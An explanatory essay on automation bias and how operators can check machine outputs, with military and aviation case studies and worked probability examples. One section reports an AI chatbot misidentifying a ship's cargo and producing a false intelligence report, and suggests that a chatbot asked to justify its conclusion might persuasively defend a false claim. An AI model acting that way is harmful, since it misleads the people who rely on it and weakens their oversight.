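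Some evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with the task and relied less on wrong AI output when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

### Whose loss?

The value of a check depends on whose losses the formula counts. Suppose the loss of 1,000 falls mostly on patients or aircrews, and the operator would suffer only 200 of it, through blame or a damaged career. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, a check is still worth 16 to everyone together, but only 3.2 to the operator, which is less than the effort of checking, valued at 5. The operator will therefore skip the check, and that is the right choice from their own point of view.

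In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model an employee who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. Their formula resembles the one above but also accounts for the effort of redoing a task after catching an error, and the chance of then getting it wrong. They prove that when two workers differ only slightly in how well they spot errors, one may check the AI's work while the other hands everything over unchecked. A more accurate AI can also make some workers less valuable to their employer, because they stop checking. None of this requires bias, since the workers in the model know exactly how good the AI is.

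An air-defence operator who expects severe punishment for shooting down a friendly aircraft may check the machine's decisions more than their commander would like. But if they expect worse treatment for letting a missile through, they may approve a decision to fire too readily.

### Where the rational account fails

The argument for deferring to the machine is strongest for routine work with modest stakes, and weakens as the stakes rise. When the loss is 100,000 instead of 1,000 and a check still costs 5, checking is worthwhile if the machine is wrong more than about once in 16,000 outputs. Someone defending an unchecked shot at an aircraft would have to argue that the check itself could do great harm, which it might if the delay let a real missile through.

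The formula also needs an error rate, which operators rarely know. Lijo calculates that in the 600-minute example, a person would have to check 352 outputs in a row and find them all correct to be 95% confident that the error rate was low enough to stop checking. An air-defence crew may never see 352 real missiles. Overestimating the machine wastes more time than underestimating it. Someone who checks seriously but believes the machine to be ten times better than it is loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, including the time lost to missed errors, while someone who believes it ten times worse loses about seven. A check therefore has some value even when it finds nothing, because the operator learns how good the machine is. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) similarly argues that as errors become rare in AI systems that carry out long tasks, checking matters less for catching them and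 more for keeping people's trust accurate.

Operators who stop checking altogether because the machine is usually right can miss errors concentrated in a small group of tracks. Suppose one track in twenty has a warning sign, such as a silent transponder on a route that friendly jets use, and the machine with the 0.5% average error rate is wrong on 8.1% of those tracks but only 0.1% of the others. Checking every track isn't worthwhile, but checking only those with a warning sign is worth about 65 per check and would reduce undetected errors from 50 in 10,000 to about 18.

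The formula mainly explains why people don't check. It cannot easily explain the students who had already done most of the work of checking by opening the drug reference, and then obeyed the alert that the reference contradicted. Rational deference and automation bias both occur, and a count of wrong approvals does not distinguish between them.

### Does time pressure make it worse?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people in a hurry defer more to automation, as we would expect them to if checking takes time. Rosbach and colleagues cite 2008 work by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less.

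The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment relied more on the AI under a countdown, but they didn't give up right answers more often. However, they gave up only 38 right answers in the whole experiment, too few to rule out a moderate increase. In the statistical analysis of their numerical estimates, the AI's figure influenced a pathologist's final estimate nearly as much as the pathologist's own earlier figure did.

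Automation bias can occur without time pressure. The medical students who obeyed false alarms had no time limit, and typically took under three minutes on a short case. Whether hurry makes people defer more may depend on which step they can most easily skip. If consulting the machine takes extra time, they may ignore it and decide for themselves. In the air-defence battery, the label is already on the screen, so a hurried operator is most likely to skip the call to the neighbouring battery.

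### What would help with each cause

Operators whose attention wanders need fewer competing duties and some experience of the machine failing. A more prominent "check this" message is unlikely to help, because Skitka's prompt had no effect and no prompt appears when a machine misses a problem. Supervisors could plant failures in training, as Bahner and colleagues did. Planting them on a live console is riskier, because an operator might dismiss a real missile as another test.

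Where effort is the obstacle, designers can make the check easier. If the screen showed the neighbouring radar's height reading beside the label, and this cut the effort of checking in the example from 5 to 1, the break-even error rate would fall from 0.625% to 0.125%. The machine that is wrong 0.5% of the time would then be worth checking, and 10 errors in 10,000 would get through instead of 50. Directing operators to the doubtful cases would also save effort, as long as the warning signs don't come from the same faulty input as the label.

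An easy check doesn't help an operator who looks at the reading without taking it in. That operator may need to do something with it, such as record the height and heading before the label appears. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing.

It is harder to make operators take responsibility for decisions. The student experiments suggest that holding people to account for the accuracy of their decisions helps, but the pilots showed no benefit, and adding a second person to watch the same screen may help very little. Where operators skip checks because someone else bears the loss, training them about bias doesn't address the cause. Their organisation would have to allow time for checks and stop penalising people for the resulting delays.

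## What happened in real cases where the machine's output was or was not checked?

It is hard to establish whether automation bias caused a real disaster, because nobody can rerun the events without the machine. People have drawn lessons about trusting computers from all five cases below, although in one of them the computer had the right figure throughout.

### The Soviet missile alarm (1983)

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a Soviet command centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and within minutes it reported four more. It analysed signals from satellites that monitored American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether an attack had begun.

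Petrov had very little to check the warning against. As he described the night in interviews years later, the specialists watching the satellites' pictures could not see any missiles. Ground radar showed nothing either, but it could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, which would take several more minutes. So he relied mainly on what he knew about nuclear war and the satellite system. He expected a first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since an attack with five would leave the Soviet Union able to hit back. The system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been about 50 percent sure. No missiles came, and the satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

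Invented figures show how much the number of missiles could matter. Suppose that on any given night a false alarm is ten times as likely as a real attack, and that half of all false alarms would show five missiles or fewer, but only one real attack in twenty would begin with so few. If an alarm shows five or fewer, the odds that it is false are 10 × (0.5 ÷ 0.05), or 100 to 1. But if half of all real attacks would also begin with so few missiles, aimed at the country's leaders, the number would not help the officer tell a false alarm from a real attack, and the odds would be 10 to 1.

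Petrov resisted automation bias by weighing the alarm against other evidence and rejecting it. But most of that evidence was background knowledge, and it would have misled him if the United States had opened with a small strike. How much depended on him is also uncertain. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system, so his superiors might have waited for the radar whatever he told them.

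### The USS Vincennes (1988)

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf region when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. Both airliners and military jets used the airport. About seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at the aircraft and killed all 290 people on board.

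The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner by radar and recorded its measurements. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), compared those recordings with the crew's memories. The recordings showed the airliner climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots. Crew members had reported it at 7,800 feet, flying at 445 knots and descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display showed the altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare one reading with the next during a gun battle.

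One later explanation for the mistake is that the system reused a track number. Two ships had given the airliner different numbers, and the system kept one and assigned the other to a distant aircraft that was losing height. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the distant aircraft instead of the airliner.

The crew also believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. One of them had reported a transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, although the recordings contained only the airliner's civilian code. Fogarty's investigators thought the operator had probably left the equipment set to the distance of the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A timetable in the control room listed the flight, but the airliner had left late and the crew member who looked it up missed it. The aircraft did not reply to the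 ship's radio warnings, which made it seem more threatening.

Writers still disagree about the cause. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) calls automation bias a primary cause, because Aegis displayed the airliner with the symbol for a fighter and the crew fired despite contradictory data. But in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) recalls that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data had played a major part.

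Automation bias is a poor explanation for the error about height, because a crew that followed the machine would have known that the aircraft was climbing. Crootof has a better case on the identification, since people elsewhere in the control room seem to have accepted "F-14" as something a sensor had established. Even that error apparently began when a person attached a real signal to the wrong aircraft. The crew were expecting an attack, and they had reason to. A year earlier, another American ship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, had fired nothing in its own defence when an Iraqi jet hit it with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

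### The Patriot and the Tornado (2003)

In March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, so the operators thought it was heading for them.

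The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) traces the Patriot's misclassification of a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile to its classification rule. The system recognised these missiles partly by their flight path and by the absence of a friendly transponder reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile worldwide, although the crew needed to recognise only those that Iraq might have. The Tornado was descending towards the battery and its transponder did not reply, probably because of a power fault, so it met every criterion.

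The operators had about a minute and few ways to check the computer's classification. Their battery had no voice or data links to its headquarters because the radio equipment was still on its way from the United States. Headquarters might have been able to tell them that a friendly jet was due. They could also have waited, and according to the ministry's summary, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting might have killed the battery's crew.

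Hawley and colleagues' remark about Patriot misclassifications describes this accident well, but the operators' part in it is harder to judge. They followed a wrong label, which is a commission error if they had usable evidence against it, but they had almost none. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats and did not prepare them to spot false alarms. Automation bias may explain why nobody thought of waiting, but the people who wrote the training and the classification rule had made a decision to fire very likely before the Tornado took off.

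### The Chinese ship (2026)

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September that the claim was false and had come from an AI chatbot.

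*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what CNN's sources said about how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave the chatbot intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report. By the time officials discovered the mistake, armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air.

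In Schuler's summary, officials stopped the operation after they looked more closely at the intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a Special Operations Command analyst found out that AI had generated the report. In both accounts, someone went back to the source material before the planned boarding. CNN relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called the report "entirely false". It could not find out what the ship was carrying.

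The analyst probably made a commission error. The intelligence that the chatbot had misread was available, and nobody has reported an emergency that left no time to read it. The officers who prepared the boarding, however, may not have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo. If so, they were trusting a colleague's report as they normally would, and could hardly have allowed for a chatbot's mistakes. The report's familiar format hid its provenance, the record of where the information came from, when someone gathered it and how people or machines had processed it.

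Schuler also reports that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information from AI, and that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures. The operation therefore depended on whether someone happened to check the AI's information.

### The school in Minab (2026)

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the base. Reed (2026) notes in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* that satellite images from 2016 already showed a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school. American records still listed the building as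 a military site.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives the lowest, 156, including 120 children. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and estimated the total at between 157 and 168. The same article says Iranian state media also reported 168 deaths. But Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died, a total of 182. Airwars' estimate is the best documented because it rests on a list of names.

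The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American intelligence analyst had noticed the change years before and recorded it in 2019, in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People later reviewed the building several times without correcting the database entry. An American official told the Associated Press that the staff who prepared targets did not know the building was a school.

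The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports CNN's finding that the military's target-development software contained alerts telling users to recheck outdated intelligence. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

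### Did AI or people cause the Minab strike?

Much of the argument concerns the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield, and proposed how to attack each target. RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* reports that planners could also use Maven to draw up target lists from the existing database, aided by AI tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

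On one reading, Maven recommended the school from outdated records and the staff trusted it too much. The most detailed version comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises in a partisan newsletter. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that preparing and vetting lists of targets used to take hours, and that Maven had cut this to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. (Erfan's headline goes further than the article, which lists over-reliance on AI as only one of three failures.)

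If that account is right, those staff made an omission error, like the medical students who missed dangerous drugs when the prescribing system gave no warning. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Whether or not Palantir was responsible, the staff would have been relying on a check that nobody was performing.

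Others blame the people who kept the database and approved the target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who said a fixed site like this one would have come from a list that people had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would normally recheck such targets in the day or two before a strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. Crootof thinks bad data probably led to the strike, and blames the Pentagon for a deeply flawed targeting process.

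Staff cuts may have removed another check. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. A former official told the Associated Press that cuts at another Pentagon office had stopped work on updating its lists of schools, hospitals and other places the military must not attack.

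The two readings are compatible, because Maven could have passed on an error that people had made years earlier, but the evidence that people were at fault is stronger. Several news organisations have reported the outdated entry and the analyst's lost note, and CNN had three sources for the ignored warnings. No public evidence establishes that Maven picked out this building on its own, or that a planner working without it would have left the building off the list. The commanders who bypassed the warnings can't have been deferring to the machine, because those warnings were the machine's prompts to check.

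Albergotti's article appeared in March, before the reports that commanders had ignored warnings and that staff had expected Maven to catch bad data. Its conclusion that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong" was therefore too firm. Over-reliance on Maven may well have contributed, but would explain only part of what happened.

### The investigation and the changes since

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. According to Cohen, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment had already suggested this within a week of the strike. A third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. An American official told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace it, and that the investigators had submitted their findings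 to Central Command in April.

The Pentagon has not published its report on the strike. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to hold it back until after the midterm elections of 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that it was still unreleased. President Trump has said that he doesn't think the United States carried out the strike and doubts that any report can be conclusive. Without the report, almost everything known about Maven's part in the strike comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or their superiors.

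The clearest change since the strike is to Maven. According to Erfan's summary, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for reasons to disqualify the target, and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon also announced a programme of AI agents, and that some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps.

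The Pentagon has not said publicly that it has also changed its rules on who must verify an old target. According to The Decoder, American doctrine makes vetting the intelligence behind a target optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. In July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the defence secretary what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. If CNN's sources are right, those questions matter more than the new function in Maven, because another alert is of little use if commanders are free to bypass it.

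### Which check would have exposed the error?

The table compares the two remedies across the five cases. The answers are judgments about events that did not happen, and some are much more certain than others.

| Case | Would the raw data have exposed the error? | Would asking the system "why?" have exposed it? | Does automation bias explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm | Only with data from another kind of sensor | Perhaps | No, Petrov rejected the alarm |
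| *Vincennes* | Yes, the recorded height was rising | Perhaps for the identification, not for the height | Only a small part, if any |
| Patriot | No, the main readings were true | Yes, if the crew understood the answer in time | Partly |
| Chinese ship | Yes, and it apparently did | Uncertain | Probably, for the analyst |
| Minab | Yes, with a recent satellite picture | Yes, if the answer gave the age of the record | Partly at most |

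The *Vincennes* crew shot down a civilian aircraft and the Patriot crew a friendly one, both within minutes, but the two crews needed different information. Correct figures for height and speed would have undermined the *Vincennes* crew's belief that a fighter was diving at them. Such figures would have strengthened the Patriot crew's belief that a missile was coming, because the Tornado really was descending towards them. The Patriot crew needed to know that the computer's definition of a missile was broad enough to include a jet with a broken transponder. Even that would have helped only if somebody in the battery knew which missiles Iraq had and could think it through within a minute.

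The light that the satellites detected was real, so Petrov could not have settled the matter by studying their signals more closely. He needed a sensor that clouds and sunlight would not affect in the same way, such as the ground radar. If he could have asked why the computer reported missiles, an accurate answer would have cited bright spots over an American missile field. Asking more specifically why the spots were missiles and not reflected sunlight might have revealed that the software did not handle reflections properly.

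For the Chinese ship, the useful question would have been which line of the manifest mentioned nuclear components, because that asks for the raw data. If the chatbot had been asked only to justify its conclusion, it might have defended a false claim convincingly and left the analyst more confident than before.

The raw data behind the Minab target was probably accurate when it was collected. The building had belonged to the base, so an old picture would have supported the label. A reviewer needed to get a new picture or ask how old the existing one was. The software apparently warned about the data's age unprompted, and commanders went ahead. Neither remedy works when someone knows a check is due and decides not to wait for it.

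The *Vincennes* case also shows that displaying better data is not always enough. The crew had the aircraft's correct height on their screens, but some may have read the number without noticing that it was rising, much as the students in the prescribing experiment opened the right page and still obeyed a false alarm. An upward arrow might have helped more than showing the same number twice.

### Hindsight and famous cases

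Readers who know that Flight 655 was an airliner will easily notice that its recorded altitude was rising. The crew had to pick this out from radio calls, gunfire and several other tracks, without knowing which detail would matter. Investigators had weeks to study recordings of a decision that took minutes. They could also treat the recorded altitude as true, but a crew in combat has to consider that an instrument may be wrong.

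These cases became famous because of how they ended. Petrov is seen as a hero because the alarm was false, but if he had used the same reasoning to dismiss five real missiles, he would be the standard example of an operator who distrusted a good machine. Newspapers rarely report on officers who reject a routine false alarm or approve a correct recommendation without checking it. Five cases chosen for their drama therefore cannot show how often operators check, or whether checking usually helps.

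Nobody outside the military knows how many of the first day's other targets in Iran had outdated records, how many of those errors someone caught, or how often Maven helped. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries cannot say whether AI tools are making things better or worse unless they assess the effects afterwards. Such assessments are possible. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

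## How can an operator confirm what the sensors report?

Before operators can confirm the data behind a label, they need to know which data produced it. By the time "hostile missile" appears on a screen, a computer has processed the original sensor readings in several stages, and each stage can add an error that later stages pass on.

### From a radar echo to a recommendation

The invented air-defence battery depends on readings from its radar, which sends out a pulse and works out an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return. A broken or badly adjusted radar reports false positions, and an enemy can make a working one do the same by transmitting fake echoes. A sensor can also respond correctly to something its designers didn't allow for, like the sunlight that apparently set off the alarm on Petrov's shift.

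To draw a track, the computer then groups echoes that seem to come from the same object. If two aircraft cross or fly close together, it may merge them, and a high jet followed by a low one can look like a single object in a steep dive. Many systems also combine data from different sensors in one track. Air traffic control displays do this, according to *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024). They combine radar, which updates an aircraft's position every 5 to 12 seconds, with positions that aircraft broadcast every second, into one result for the controller. A jet flying at 250 metres per second travels 1.25 to 3 kilometres between radar updates, so two accurate sensors can place it in different spots only because one reading is older.

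Next, the computer matches the track with stored records, such as the list of friendly flights due back. For a target on the ground, the record may be an entry in a database of buildings. A record can be out of date even when every sensor works. The entry for the school in Minab, for example, still listed it as a military site.

The computer then classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and other features with its rules. The label can be wrong even if every input is true, as it was for the Tornado. Finally, the system turns the label into advice, which adds further assumptions. Even a correctly labelled missile may need no response if it will land in empty desert.

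An error early in this chain is hard to spot at the end because the later steps are consistent with it. If merged echoes create a false dive, the displayed height falls, the label fits the falling height, and the advice fits the label.

### What the screen would have to show

The best way to expose a merged track is to show the raw data beside the label. An operator who can see the separate echoes may notice two strings of dots where the computer has drawn one line. Raw echoes help less if the radar itself is faulty, but a sensor can sometimes report its own condition. Clarke, an engineer at Oxford, helped develop a "self-validating" sensor, which diagnoses its own faults and attaches an uncertainty to each measurement. The demonstration used an industrial flow meter.

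To catch a stale record, the operator needs to know where it came from and when it was last confirmed. The screen could show both, for example that the height came from the battery's own radar two seconds ago and the flight list from headquarters at six that morning. Records go stale faster when the thing they describe changes quickly, so a jet's position is useless after ten minutes, while a runway map is probably still right after ten years. The date of the last check matters more than the date of the file, because copying an old entry into a new database makes it look recent.

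A faulty sensor often disagrees with a working one, but a display can hide the disagreement. If one radar puts an aircraft at 9,000 metres and another puts it at 3,000, a computer that averages them will show 6,000, a height that neither radar reported. Real fusion software is more sophisticated, but it still outputs a single position. If the screen showed both heights, the operator would know that at least one of them was wrong.

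These checks don't expose a bad classification rule, because every item on the screen could be true even if the rule is bad. Showing the system's confidence might help operators notice a bad rule, as long as the figure changes from case to case.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 landing approaches in a moving simulator, where a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The display showed both the current level and how it had changed over time, according to a presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association.

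Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. The pilots could feel the aircraft respond, but an air-defence operator usually gets less chance to reverse a decision, because nobody can see whether a shot was right until it hits.

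Confidence also has a serious weakness as a check, because the system normally calculates it from the same readings as the label. A false reading that looks clean can therefore produce a very confident error. The false Soviet missile alarm, for example, came with the highest reliability rating.

Every extra display also takes attention. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) warns that dashboards meant to make an AI system more transparent add complexity, which can compromise human control. An operator with one minute can probably use only two or three displays, so designers have to choose the ones most likely to reveal a fatal error.

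### How much does a second sensor add?

Suppose 2% of the tracks that reach the battery are hostile, and the battery's system correctly labels 95% of those hostile (its hit rate) but also labels 5% of the others hostile by mistake (its false-alarm rate). Out of 100,000 tracks, the system labels as hostile 1,900 of the 2,000 hostile tracks and 4,900 of the 98,000 harmless ones. A "hostile" label is therefore right in 1,900 of 6,800 cases, or about 28%.

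The operator now calls a neighbouring battery, whose system has the same two rates. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, the second will also label 95% of the 1,900 real threats as hostile, but only 5% of the 4,900 false alarms. That leaves 1,805 hostile tracks and 245 harmless ones, so when both systems label a track hostile, they are right about 88% of the time.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

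odds after the label = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds that a track is hostile start at 1 to 49. Each independent "hostile" label multiplies them by 95 ÷ 5, or 19. They are 19 to 49 after the first label and 361 to 49 after the second. The table shows what happens to the tracks that the first system has labelled hostile.

| Second system | Hostile tracks | Harmless tracks | Chance that the track is hostile |
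|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% |
| Independent, and agrees | 1,805 | 245 | 88% |
| Independent, and disagrees | 95 | 4,655 | 2% |
| Repeats one in five of the first system's false alarms, and agrees | 1,805 | 980 | 65% |
| Reads the same feed and applies the same rule | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% |

If an independent system disagrees, the chance returns to 2%, as it was before either system reported, because conflicting reports from two equally good systems cancel out.

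A second system that reads the same feed and applies the same rule will always agree with the first, even when the label is wrong, so its agreement adds no evidence. But the operator sees two systems reporting a hostile track whether or not they share a feed. Unless the screen shows where each system got its data, the operator can't tell a 28% chance that the track is hostile from an 88% chance.

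Partly shared errors are probably more common. If the second system repeats one in five of the first one's false alarms, instead of the one in twenty expected by chance, agreement raises the figure only to 65%. Two batteries with separate radars but the same software would both mislabel a jet that fits the rule for missiles. A second Patriot beside the first would probably have mislabelled the Tornado too. The list of flights due back would be a better check in such a case, because a broken transponder does not affect it.

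These figures also depend on how common hostile tracks are. If one track in five were hostile, the first label alone would be correct about 83% of the time. A crew that moves from a quiet area to the front should therefore give the label much more weight, even if the machine is the same.

Requiring confirmation also means missing more hostile tracks. If the battery fired only when two independent systems agreed, it would fire on 245 harmless tracks instead of 4,900, but it would let 195 hostile ones through instead of 100. The commander of an airfield under heavy attack might reasonably reject that trade-off. Even when both systems agreed, about one shot in eight would be aimed at something harmless, which is far too many if the harmless tracks are airliners.

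### The alert that was missing from the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automated system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from one sensor. The sensor measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a second sensor that could have exposed a false reading, but MCAS did not use it.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor had given MCAS false information and that MCAS had forced the nose down (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in "strikingly similar circumstances" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The two crashes killed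 346 people.

An "AOA DISAGREE" alert should have appeared in the cockpit whenever the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. According to *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, a later letter from members of the same committee, Boeing discovered this in August 2017, more than a year before the first crash, and decided to wait nearly three years to fix it.

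The Indonesian accident report, as reproduced by World of Aviation, lists both the reliance on one sensor and the missing alert as contributing factors. Boeing has said that the alert was not essential to flying the plane. But according to investigators cited in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, flight crews could not document the badly calibrated sensor without it. The aircraft had trouble with the same sensor on its previous flight, so a working alert might have led mechanics to the fault before the fatal flight.

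It is less certain that the alert would have saved the crew once they were in the air. When two sensors disagree, pilots can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which. Boeing had also hidden the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to the House report quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, so pilots who saw the alert would not have known that an automated system was using one of the two sensors to steer the plane. They would also have had very little time. Business Jet Traveler reports that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS, whereas federal guidelines assume that pilots need four.

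Automation bias is a poor explanation for these crashes, because the pilots fought the automation. The machine lacked a check on its sensor readings. A computer can compare two readings in a fraction of a second, faster than any pilot, and leave the controls alone if they differ. It makes little sense to rely on the operator for a comparison that needs no judgment.

### Do people look at the data when they can?

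Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments in which a total of 256 students looked after a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers of the finished product and showed a red light for a faulty one or a green light for a good one. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate never changed, but the experimenters varied how many containers were faulty, so a red light was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The students knew these odds. They also had to order chemicals, which involved mental arithmetic.

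In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. Sixteen of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less ignored at least nine in ten of them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, but it was a sensible policy for most of these students, because ignoring every alarm gives the most right answers when most alarms are false and nobody can tell which.

The second experiment let students open an image of the container that always showed correctly whether it was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. The students checked most alarms even when nine in ten were false.

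The students checked much less when 90% of alarms were true, and usually just obeyed the alarm. As a result, the students with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, compared with 87% when 90% were true.

The students with the worst alarms checked too often by the experiment's scoring. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two. Checking an alarm with a 10% chance of being right therefore gained an average of only 0.4 points over ignoring it, while eight seconds spent on orders would have earned about one point. The same calculation applies to alarms with a 90% chance of being right, but the students obeyed most of those without checking. They accepted a one-in-ten risk of reworking a good container but checked to avoid the same risk of passing a faulty one.

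Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. The students may have thought that missing a fault in a chemical plant was worse than reworking a good container, even though the scoring treated both mistakes alike. Or people may generally mind a mistake less when they make it by obeying a machine than by ignoring it. The second explanation is more worrying for air defence, where obeying a false "hostile" label can kill an aircrew rather than just waste a little time.

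Students checked only slightly less often in the third experiment, where the check was more laborious and took about 14 seconds. Giving them more to do had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, the check was as easy as in the second, but the students also had to replace coolant in the plant. Those with the least reliable alarms now ignored most of them, and those whose alarms were right 70% of the time mostly obeyed them without checking. This suggests that designers who make checking easier may achieve less than managers who give operators fewer other tasks.

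The students also often trusted green lights without checking them. In the second experiment, those whose green lights were right 93% of the time checked about 40% of them, and those whose green lights were right 98% of the time checked almost none. In the busier fourth experiment, the 40% rate fell to about 9%. An operator with several tasks is therefore likely to miss a threat that the machine has failed to flag, even when one click would show the evidence.

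Judging by these results, an operator who knew that a "hostile" label was right only 28% of the time would probably check it, if the screen offered a way to check and the battery was not too busy. Both conditions are hard to meet. Unlike a real crew, the students also knew exactly how reliable their alarms were and had a check that never gave a wrong answer.

### Readings that have to fit together

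When the check may be wrong, an operator can look for readings that cannot all be true. If ten litres of water a minute flow into a tank and six flow out, the tank should gain four litres a minute. If the level stays the same, either a reading is false or the tank is leaking. An ecological interface draws these relations as a picture on a display, so the operator can see a mismatch at a glance. In air defence, if one radar shows an object descending at 200 metres per second, the object should be 2,000 metres lower after ten seconds. If another radar still shows it at its original height, one of the radars is wrong.

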